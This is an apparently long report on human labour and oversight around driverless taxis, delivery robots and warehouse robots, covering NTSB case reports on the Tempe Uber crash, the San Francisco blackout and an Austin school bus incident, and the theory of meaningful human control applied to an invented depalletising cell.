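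*Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes two studies from George Washington University on how work changes when taxis lose their drivers. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston used observation and interviews to trace where a driver's tasks go. Some tasks spread across several roles, some merge into a new job, and the automated system also creates support jobs. For example, a taxi driver who notices a mess on the back seat decides whether to keep working and cleans it up. In a driverless fleet, a remote assistant may check the cabin while someone at a depot does the cleaning.

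The depot worker interviewed in *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) said the job involved cleaning up a lot of excrement, and that this wasn't the nastiest thing in the cars. No company figure covers this part of the work, but one worker's account can't establish how common such messes are across the fleet.

The other study, by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, drew on interviews with 27 operational and regulatory experts. Its models suggest that replacing conventional taxis with driverless ones could cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76% and raise the average pay of the jobs that remain. The average could rise without anyone getting a raise, simply because the lowest-paid jobs were lost. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how many cars each worker can support, and the companies' refusal makes those assumptions hard to check.

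The best-known accounts of the new warehouse jobs often come through employers. Amazon says its robots have created hundreds of new job categories, including floor monitors and maintenance engineers, and quotes a worker in Spokane who moved into a more technical role. Amazon's Vulcan robot also handles the highest and lowest shelves, which spares people from climbing ladders and bending. These are real benefits, but Amazon chose whom to quote. Its account leaves out how often Vulcan interrupts workers and whether their productivity targets allow for the time.

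Data workers also help robots, usually after the robot has acted. For *Stow*, people marked up camera images to train the robot's vision and labelled the outcomes of 100,000 real attempts. For *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) interviewed people in India and the United States who do this kind of work through online platforms. They describe unpaid time spent searching for tasks, little contact with the people who set them, and platforms that close accounts without explanation. Many workers coped with the isolation by helping each other. These findings concern open platforms and may not apply to a robot company's own annotators.

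Gig workers also deal with problems at the roadside. A Waymo can't drive off if a passenger leaves a door ajar, so the company pays someone to close it. A DoorDash courier in Atlanta was offered $6.25, plus $5 on completion (Gioino, 2026, *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid*). In Los Angeles, tow operators get jobs through an app called Honk, which pay about $22 to $24 for closing a door and $60 to $80 for a tow. *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* (Jacobs) quotes Evangelica Cuevas, who runs a towing company there, as saying that finding the car alone can take from ten minutes to an hour, and that the fee doesn't always cover fuel and labour.

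Waymo pays only the fee for such a call, however long the search takes. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* reports that the company doesn't give rescuers the car's exact location. If Waymo paid for search time, it would have a stronger reason to share the location or to fit doors that close themselves.

### People who never took the job

A Waymo with an open door may also play a message through a speaker, asking anyone nearby to close it. Passers-by who do so are not paid, though closing the door may clear the road. Pedestrians also help delivery robots without being asked. In *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, Rojas (2026) mentions a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot, and one of them then walked beside it with both arms around it. The study shows that strangers help, but not how often,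 because people post videos of unusual or touching moments. Company records may also omit this help, since a company could count a trip as fully autonomous if a pedestrian frees the robot before it calls an operator.

Anyone can walk past a favour like this, which takes a few seconds, but police officers and firefighters can't ignore a car that is blocking a road in an emergency. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, an investigation from March 2026, identified at least six cases in which officers or firefighters had to move a Waymo themselves. In one, the highway patrol was turning traffic around on a freeway during a grass fire near Redwood City, California, and the car couldn't turn around. A Waymo employee called the emergency services and asked for officers to drive the car away and arrange transport for its passenger. An officer spent about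 30 minutes moving the car, according to Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026), an AI-written summary of the investigation.

In this call, the car depended on its remote assistant, who could give advice but couldn't drive, and the assistant then depended on a police officer during a fire.

In March 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. An officer talking to Waymo took nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The ambulance took another route, and officials said the delay did no serious harm. At another intersection, police and firefighters tried for several minutes to direct Waymos with hand signals, The Austin Chronicle reports. The cars moved only after the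 responders contacted remote assistance, a request that usually comes from the car.

Emergency crews also check on passengers who fall asleep in driverless taxis, where there is no driver to wake them. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) reports that sleeping riders have prompted emergency calls, and that Los Angeles firefighters woke one man on his way home from a party to ask if he was all right.

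Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for these cars. Waymo replied that responders had asked for a way to move stalled cars, and that it didn't want this to become the default, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Both statements can be true, because an officer would rather move a car that is blocking an ambulance than wait for a tow truck, but would prefer not to have to move cars at all.

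The available counts are too incomplete to show how large the burden is. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, recorded 63 manual retrievals of Waymos during the December 2025 power cut. First responders directly handled at least two of them, which suggests that emergency crews moved few cars themselves. But the count leaves out the time they spent on the phone to Waymo or directing traffic around the cars, and half an hour of an officer's time matters more in an emergency than half an hour of a tow driver's. Austin's public dashboard lists 248 incidents with automated vehicles since 2023, but it mixes stalled cars with collisions and near misses. TechCrunch found six cases through public records, body-camera footage and interviews, so six is a minimum. Waymo could provide a much better figure by publishing every case in which someone outside the company moved one of its cars.

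### Who absorbs the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names a kind of misplaced blame after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system bears the moral and legal responsibility for its failure, although they had little control over what it did. Blaming that person protects the technology and the company behind it.

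Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' or pilots' errors and gave less weight to the system that had left them with confusing information. The argument applies only when people are blamed for more than they could control, so it doesn't clear every operator, and somebody has to establish how much control each person had.

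Remote assistants fit the description well. They see a scene through cameras, answer within seconds and can't make the vehicle do anything it rejects. After the school bus incident, Markey's office asked whether the assistant had an American licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the advice. The licence is the easiest of these to report and the only one that concerns the individual assistant. Waymo says its car decides whether to accept advice. That ought to protect its assistants, because the company can hardly blame the assistant alone when the car accepts it. Tesla's remote drivers have more control over the car, so they would find it harder to argue that the system was responsible.

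First responders and passers-by have even less protection. An officer who moves a driverless car during an emergency might damage it, and a pedestrian who frees a delivery robot might push it into a cyclist's path. Neither chose to work with the machine, and the pedestrian has had no training.

Plus One stores each request with the crew chief's answer, so a wrong click is easy to trace. A record of the click alone makes the crew chief look responsible for whatever followed. An investigator can see whether anyone could reasonably have answered better if the record also includes the image on the screen, the time the crew chief had and the number of other robots waiting.

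## Case reports: a call not made, too many calls, and a wrong answer

Investigators and regulators can obtain records that companies rarely publish, such as sensor logs, video of an operator's face and the exact wording of a car's question. These records show step by step how three calls from self-driving cars failed.

### Tempe, 2018: a call not made

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat. The fullest account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

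| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and labels it a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Relabels it as unknown and assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Relabels it as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Relabels it as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
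| 1.2 | Relabels it as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each time it changed the object's label, it also discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not work out that the object was crossing the road. The changing labels were a sign that the software had not reliably identified the object. But it treated unidentified objects as stationary, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was instead of calling on a person.

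Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to notice the danger and take over during that second, but nothing alerted her to it. Removing the delay alone would have helped little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Braking took about 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum that Uber allowed. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 miles an hour instead of 39.

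An earlier alert might have saved the pedestrian. At the start of the same 19 minutes, the system had sounded an alert that it was about to disengage, and the operator took control three seconds later. If she had reacted as quickly to an alert 4.2 seconds before impact, when the system had already changed its label for the pedestrian twice, she would have had just enough room to stop by braking hard. But she might have needed longer to understand an unexpected hazard in the dark.

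Volvo's own safety system could also have helped, but Uber had it switch off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. It would have avoided the collision in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results would probably have been somewhat worse.

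The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data show no interaction. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

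Uber could also have foreseen her inattention. People monitor badly when a system seems dependable, and she had already completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, though it checked its in-car video only occasionally. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety.

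The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency contributed to the crash, as did the pedestrian's drug-impaired crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors charged only the operator. In 2019, a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road.

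When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's safety system on and changed the software to keep an object's tracked path when the object's label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

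### San Francisco, 2025: too many calls

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

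Waymo (2026) later gave California's regulator a timeline. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo started returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the remaining cars.

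Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. SFCTA reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently confusing stops with cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary traffic jams, but even if all of them had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no such wait. A fleet can handle most situations well and still block streets, because one stationary car holds up everyone behind it.

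At least three cars hindered emergency services. SFCTA reports that officials at a city hearing in March 2026 described an ambulance that was delayed by 40 minutes and firefighters who were blocked while responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. Staff at the city's emergency department made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The power cut had thus overloaded both the hotline staff and the assistants who answered the cars' requests.

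Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and had not yet adapted them to its current size. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had problems.

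Waymo's own timeline supports much of this criticism. Signals had been dark for about five hours before the surge, and nearly an hour then passed before the company stopped taking riders. Waymo told the hearing that it had not paused service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. That is a good reason to finish trips already under way, but a weak one for accepting new ones. Still, Koopman's distinction between software and management is less clear than it sounds, because the rules for when a car should ask for help are part of the software, and someone at Waymo has to keep them up to date.

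The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests two further causes. The company may have sorted and assigned the waiting requests badly, which would have made delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Some cars were also blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first. Smith calls the point about sorting speculation, and Waymo has not published the data needed to check it. Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret, Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. At the hearing, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

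Waymo has since added an internal alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there no longer need to send requests at dark lights, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This should prevent another surge of the same kind, but the blackout marking would not cover the different requests that cars would send if an earthquake left debris on the roads. If the cars consistently misjudge dark intersections in some way, an assistant will no longer be there to correct them.

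In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state. The commission's staff had first asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review.

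### Austin, 2026: a wrong answer

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

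Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and another car followed. Nobody was hurt.

It was daylight and the weather was clear, but the NTSB has not yet published what the assistant saw on the screen, how long the answer took or how many other cars were waiting. The question also had two parts, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the "No" does not show which part the assistant got wrong. Five human drivers passed the bus, and the passing traffic may have made the signals look inactive to the assistant.

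A few weeks later, Waymo and six other companies assured Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The car in Austin had correctly stopped, but it started moving again because of one word from an assistant.

The account dates from March 2026 and is preliminary. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. It has since added a similar incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

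A separate inquiry concerns Waymo's software. In December 2025, the company recalled more than 3,000 cars to fix a defect that could make them pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Nobody has published how many of the incidents involved a remote assistant, but if most did not, better-trained assistants would prevent few of them.

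### Testing the three failures against the theory of asking

The theory compares the harm a machine might do by acting alone with the burden of calling a person and the chance that the person answers wrongly. In each of the three cases, the designers misjudged a different part of this comparison.

| Event | What the design assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The operator would notice a hazard without an alert | She was looking down for most of the last six seconds |
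| San Francisco | An assistant would answer promptly | Requests arrived faster than assistants could answer |
| Austin | The assistant's answer would be better than the car's own caution | The car had stopped correctly and the answer was wrong |

In Tempe, even a small risk would have justified an alert. If a fatal crash is a million times as bad as a needless chime, and an alert prevents half of the crashes it warns about, the car should chime whenever the chance of a crash is above two in a million. But a car that followed this rule might chime all day, and its operator would soon stop listening, so the alerts would prevent far fewer than half of those crashes. The right threshold depends on how often the software relabels harmless objects, which the investigation does not report.

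In San Francisco, the burden of each call rose as the queue grew, but the cars did not ask less often. The theory also includes the harm done while a machine waits for an answer, which is small for a car at the kerb and large for one in an intersection. Where there was room, the cars could have pulled over before asking. They could also have withdrawn the question once the way was clearly safe.

In Austin, a wrong "yes" would have briefly delayed an empty car, while a wrong "no" could have killed a child. Suppose passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as a needless wait, and assistants are wrong 2% of the time. Asking is then better than waiting only if the car is at least 95% sure that the signals are off. If a needless wait counts as 1 unit of harm and the signals are equally likely to be on or off, asking has an expected harm of about 10 and waiting 0.5. A car that has already stopped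 for a possible school bus should therefore usually stay there until the bus leaves. If the bus never moves and the car has to ask, it could require a second assistant to confirm a "no", though two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake.

A remedy for one of these failures can make another more likely. If Uber's car had alerted its operator to every doubtful object, a fleet built the same way could have overwhelmed its assistants in a blackout. Waymo's cars now call on people less often at dark signals, which removes a check on their confident errors. Waiting is the right default behind a school bus, but it blocked the streets in San Francisco. Designers therefore need rules that depend on what happens if the machine stays where it is.

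### How often calls succeed

None of these investigations measured how often calls succeed. If Waymo's assistants answered 1,000 questions about school buses that winter and got one wrong, their error rate was 0.1%. If they answered 20 and got one wrong, it was 5%, and the cars should hardly ever have relied on them. The investigation's findings would be much the same in either case. Waymo has the records to settle this and could publish how many questions of each type its cars send, how long they wait for answers, and how many answers are wrong.

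The available comparisons do not show whether Waymo's cars pass school buses more safely than human drivers do. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported that by January 2026 the city's school district had recorded 24 violations by Waymo's cars and more than 7,000 in total. About 98% of those who received one citation did not receive a second, whereas Waymo's cars, which all use the same driving software, kept committing violations. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief said that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week and do better than human drivers. Koopman's rough estimate is that they may do ten times worse. Neither has published the number of encounters in Austin, which is needed to decide between the two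 claims.

Some failures are also more likely to be detected than others. All of Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. A wrong answer in a city without such cameras could easily go unnoticed.

Successful calls are even less likely to leave a public record. One is publicly known only because it followed a collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo struck a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant, also in Novi, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

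## Meaningful human control in factories, warehouses and transport

Someone was on duty for each of the failed calls for human help in Tempe, San Francisco and Austin. The operator in Tempe had a brake pedal, and Waymo's assistants could answer requests from the cars, but the failures still happened. Meaningful human control requires more than having someone available to respond. The system must respond to relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands both those actions and their own responsibility for them.

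### From weapons to civilian machines

The idea of meaningful human control comes from a debate in the 2010s about weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. Critics said such weapons could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, and that no machine should decide whether a person lives or dies. They also feared a responsibility gap, in which a weapon kills someone wrongfully and nobody can fairly be blamed. The campaign group Article 36 proposed requiring people to keep meaningful control over the use of lethal force. Many governments agreed, but nobody had defined meaningful control precisely enough for engineers to design for it.

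*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) contrasts two American policies. A 2012 defence directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a later document, the Department of Transportation no longer assumes that automated vehicles need human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that civilian machines also need meaningful human control, because transport accidents kill people too. Their theory sets two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

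A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Similarly, a machine tracks a reason only if it would behave differently if the relevant facts changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Because a good record in ordinary conditions doesn't prove tracking, testers have to change the facts that matter and see whether the machine's behaviour changes too. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that tracking depends on how accurately the system perceives its surroundings.

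The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, each group meets only half of the condition and there is still a responsibility gap.

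The responsible person does not have to be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink, even if they could no longer control the car. By the same reasoning, a manager who puts a robot to work in unsuitable conditions can be responsible for what it does after the manager has gone home.

Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it in this sense. The theory also leaves open whose reasons count, and even one person's reasons can conflict. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, sorts a driver's reasons into levels that range from obeying the law and getting home to overtaking and steering. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can follow an immediate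 intention perfectly and still fail the wider one. A robot fails in this way if it clears a pallet as fast as its operator asked but crushes the goods.

### Four properties and four conditions

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn the theory into four properties that engineers can design for.

1. The system has explicit limits on where it can work and where it ought to work, and it stays within them.
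2. The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the machine's actions to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Under the third property, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The driver of a highly automated car may have final authority over it but be unable to use that authority after an hour of inattention. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the properties with an automated car and a hiring program, but they did not build or test either one.

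Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the person overseeing a system can reduce risks effectively only under four conditions.

| Condition | What it means | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does, or its effects | The stop button is broken |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and the possible remedies | A warning leaves only seconds to read it |
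| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out | The job is so dull that their attention drifts |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | Another part of their job rewards them for ignoring it |

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for dealing with the risk, and that one who also has fitting intentions is an effective overseer. These conditions apply to whoever is supposed to step in. Tracing is less demanding in this respect, because a designer or manager asleep at home can satisfy it. A warehouse could therefore pass the tracing test and still have a night worker who cannot prevent an accident.

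### What researchers have analysed and tested

Most of the applied work concerns road vehicles. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 drivers in a simulator, where they repeatedly overtook slower traffic at 50 kilometres an hour with the help of automated steering. In every automated trial, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

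The researchers compared two ways of sharing control of the steering. In one, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation gave way when the driver pushed against it and gradually took over again after the driver relaxed for more than a second. The harder the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers also felt less in control when the wheel resisted them and more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they already wanted to go.

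The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's student and research community. The researchers had also warned them that the automation might fail. George and colleagues therefore treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method of measuring control, not as general findings about drivers.

In a truck platoon, several trucks drive close together and use wireless links to match the leading truck's speed. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) applies tracking and tracing to two invented cases. In the first, three trucks approach roadworks that close their lane. The leading driver expects the automation to change lanes, loses confidence in it and swerves at the last moment. The second truck's system can't copy such a sharp turn, so it hands control to the driver 1.5 seconds before the roadworks,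 and the truck crashes.

At 20 metres a second, that driver had 30 metres, or 1.5 seconds, in which to react. Calvert and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 22 professional truck drivers needed an average of two to three seconds to take over when they were monitoring the system, and more than five when they weren't. After taking over, they needed more than ten seconds to become fully engaged in driving. The handover therefore put the driver in charge without enough time to act. Calvert and colleagues conclude that nobody, including the designers, had meaningful control at that moment, because the trucks had left the conditions they were designed for.

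In the second case, the leader of a five-truck platoon bound for a seaport leaves the motorway early to avoid possible road closures. Some of the drivers behind notice, take back the steering and arrive on time, but the others follow the leader and get stuck in a suburb. The company blames every driver who arrived late. Calvert and colleagues argue that the drivers behind had less control than the company assumed, because the platoon was designed to respond to the leader's plans and gave them little notice. Invented cases like these can expose a design weakness before anyone gets hurt, but they don't show how often it would cause trouble.

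Operators who supervise ships remotely usually have more time to respond. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes shore-based operators who step in when a ship's automation can't resolve a situation. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) distinguishes three ways of doing this. The operator instructs a whole fleet under strategic control, influences one ship's decisions under tactical control, and steers the ship under direct control.

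*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tested a system in which an AI model recognises hazards in images and chooses a safety manoeuvre, and a person on shore can override it. The researchers want one operator to supervise several vessels, but they ran the test with only one, from a control station at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They cite a survey of conventional ships in which crews could need minutes to respond and regain awareness, and often had only several minutes to deal with a hazard. A ship's slower pace therefore doesn't guarantee that the operator has enough time.

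The three kinds of control on ships would also suit a remotely supervised port crane. An operator could set the order in which several cranes unload containers, approve one crane's planned path, or move the crane directly. A crane can usually stop and hold its load, whereas a ship keeps drifting, so it should be easier to give the crane operator time to think. This is only an analogy, and a crane with people working nearby would need its own tests.

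The evidence from warehouses is mainly company reports that handovers take place, such as a report on Amazon's picking robot cited in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). Such a handover allows for what the robot can't do, but it doesn't show whether the worker has any influence over the robot. For collaborative robots, which work alongside people without a fence, Sterz and colleagues give an example but no test results. A robot that helps with assembly might need a stop button, and they would count even a reflexive press as real control. But this works only if the person sees the danger in time and can reach the button.

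### A depalletising cell at night

This invented example applies these ideas to a warehouse. In each depalletising cell, a robot arm behind a fence moves boxes from a pallet to a conveyor. At night, one supervisor looks after six cells, either from a control desk or by walking over to them. Each cell calls the supervisor on average once every 20 minutes of running time, then waits until the problem is dealt with. The supervisor spends an average of two minutes on each problem.

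To check tracking, the warehouse first lists the reasons that matter: nobody should get hurt, the goods should stay intact and the lorries should leave on time. For each reason, a tester then changes a fact and watches what the cell does. The arm should stop when someone opens the gate, and the cell should slow down or call a person when the stack leans. Suppose the cell detects damaged boxes only by a loss of suction, a cue as misleading as snow was for the image classifier. It will then send on a crushed box with a smooth lid, because the lid still gives a good seal.

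To check tracing, the warehouse asks who knows the cell's weaknesses and who accepts responsibility for them. Suppose the supplier's engineer knows that the camera often misses clear plastic wrap but assumes that the warehouse has dealt with this. The night supervisor accepts responsibility for the cells but thinks the camera can see the wrap. The cell fails the check because neither person both knows about the weakness and accepts responsibility for it.

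The warehouse could correct this by training the supervisor. It could also tell a day manager about the fault and make them responsible for keeping wrapped pallets away from the cells. The cell would then meet the tracing condition even if the supervisor never learned about the fault, but it would be unfair to blame the supervisor if a wrapped pallet got through.

| Design choice | Result | Reason |
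|---|---|---|
| The arm stops when the gate opens, however confident it is | Passes tracking | Its behaviour changes when a person could get hurt |
| The cell checks for damage by suction alone | Fails tracking | It misses damage that doesn't affect the seal |
| The cell resumes with its best guess if nobody answers | Fails tracking if a wrong guess could hurt someone | It treats silence as permission |
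| The engineer knows the fault and the supervisor has the responsibility | Fails tracing | Nobody has both |
| A manager who knows the fault decides which pallets the cells may handle | Passes tracing | One person understands both the fault and their own role |
| The supervisor can stop a cell but loses a bonus for doing so | Can pass both, but weakens oversight | The supervisor has the power to stop it and a reason not to |
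| The supervisor gets twelve cells instead of six | Can pass both, but weakens oversight | The supervisor has the same authority over each cell and less time to use it |

With six cells, the supervisor is busy about half the time, and a call waits 1 minute 17 seconds on average. With twelve, the supervisor is busy 88% of the time, and the average wait is more than five minutes. These figures rest on the same assumptions as the earlier queueing examples. The robots and the supervisor's formal powers are the same in both cases, so a review of the software alone would miss the problem.

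### Designing the call

A call should give the supervisor what they need to decide, starting with a live image, then the action the arm was about to take, anything it has already tried, and what will happen if nobody answers. Each call should ask one question at a time, unlike the car in Austin, which asked two at once. A cell should ask "Is the top box open?" rather than "Is this an undamaged box on a stable stack?" The answers should include "I can't tell", so that a supervisor with a poor image can walk over to the cell instead of guessing.

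The cell could guard against automation bias by hiding its answer until the supervisor has chosen one, but only for decisions that could hurt someone.

The time limit has to cover both the wait in the queue and the time to understand the scene, and it should be long enough for a slow supervisor on a bad night. With six cells, about three calls in ten would wait more than a minute before the supervisor could open them. A cell that resumed by itself after a minute would therefore often act without an answer.

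If nobody answers, a depalletising cell can put down its box, stop and call a second person after a few minutes. The delay may make a lorry late but is unlikely to hurt anyone. A truck on a motorway can't simply stop and wait. Calvert and colleagues point out that a truck may fail to detect the lane markings for only a short distance, and that an emergency stop would then be an overreaction. They would rather the automation kept handling the situation as well as it can than handed it to a driver who isn't ready. Designers should decide what the machine does when nobody answers before they decide how often it may call, because that fallback determines how much harm an unanswered call can do.

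Changing the machine's surroundings can make some calls for human help unnecessary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that can't safely deal with cyclists and pedestrians. A warehouse could similarly send wrapped pallets to a station where people unload them by hand.

### Designing the supervisor's job

The supervisor should be able to stop any cell, and the conveyor that all the cells feed, without asking permission. This authority is of little use if the supervisor gets into trouble for using it. Sterz and colleagues note that having to justify decisions can make people more careful, but can also discourage them from overruling a machine if they have to file a report each time. If the warehouse requires an explanation for every stop but not for letting a cell continue, it encourages the supervisor to let cells run. It could instead review a random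 sample of both kinds of decision.

Mitchell and colleagues' central argument is that even a supervisor with full authority may get worse at the job by doing it. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who oversee AI agents lose practice and come to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a plan because it reads well.

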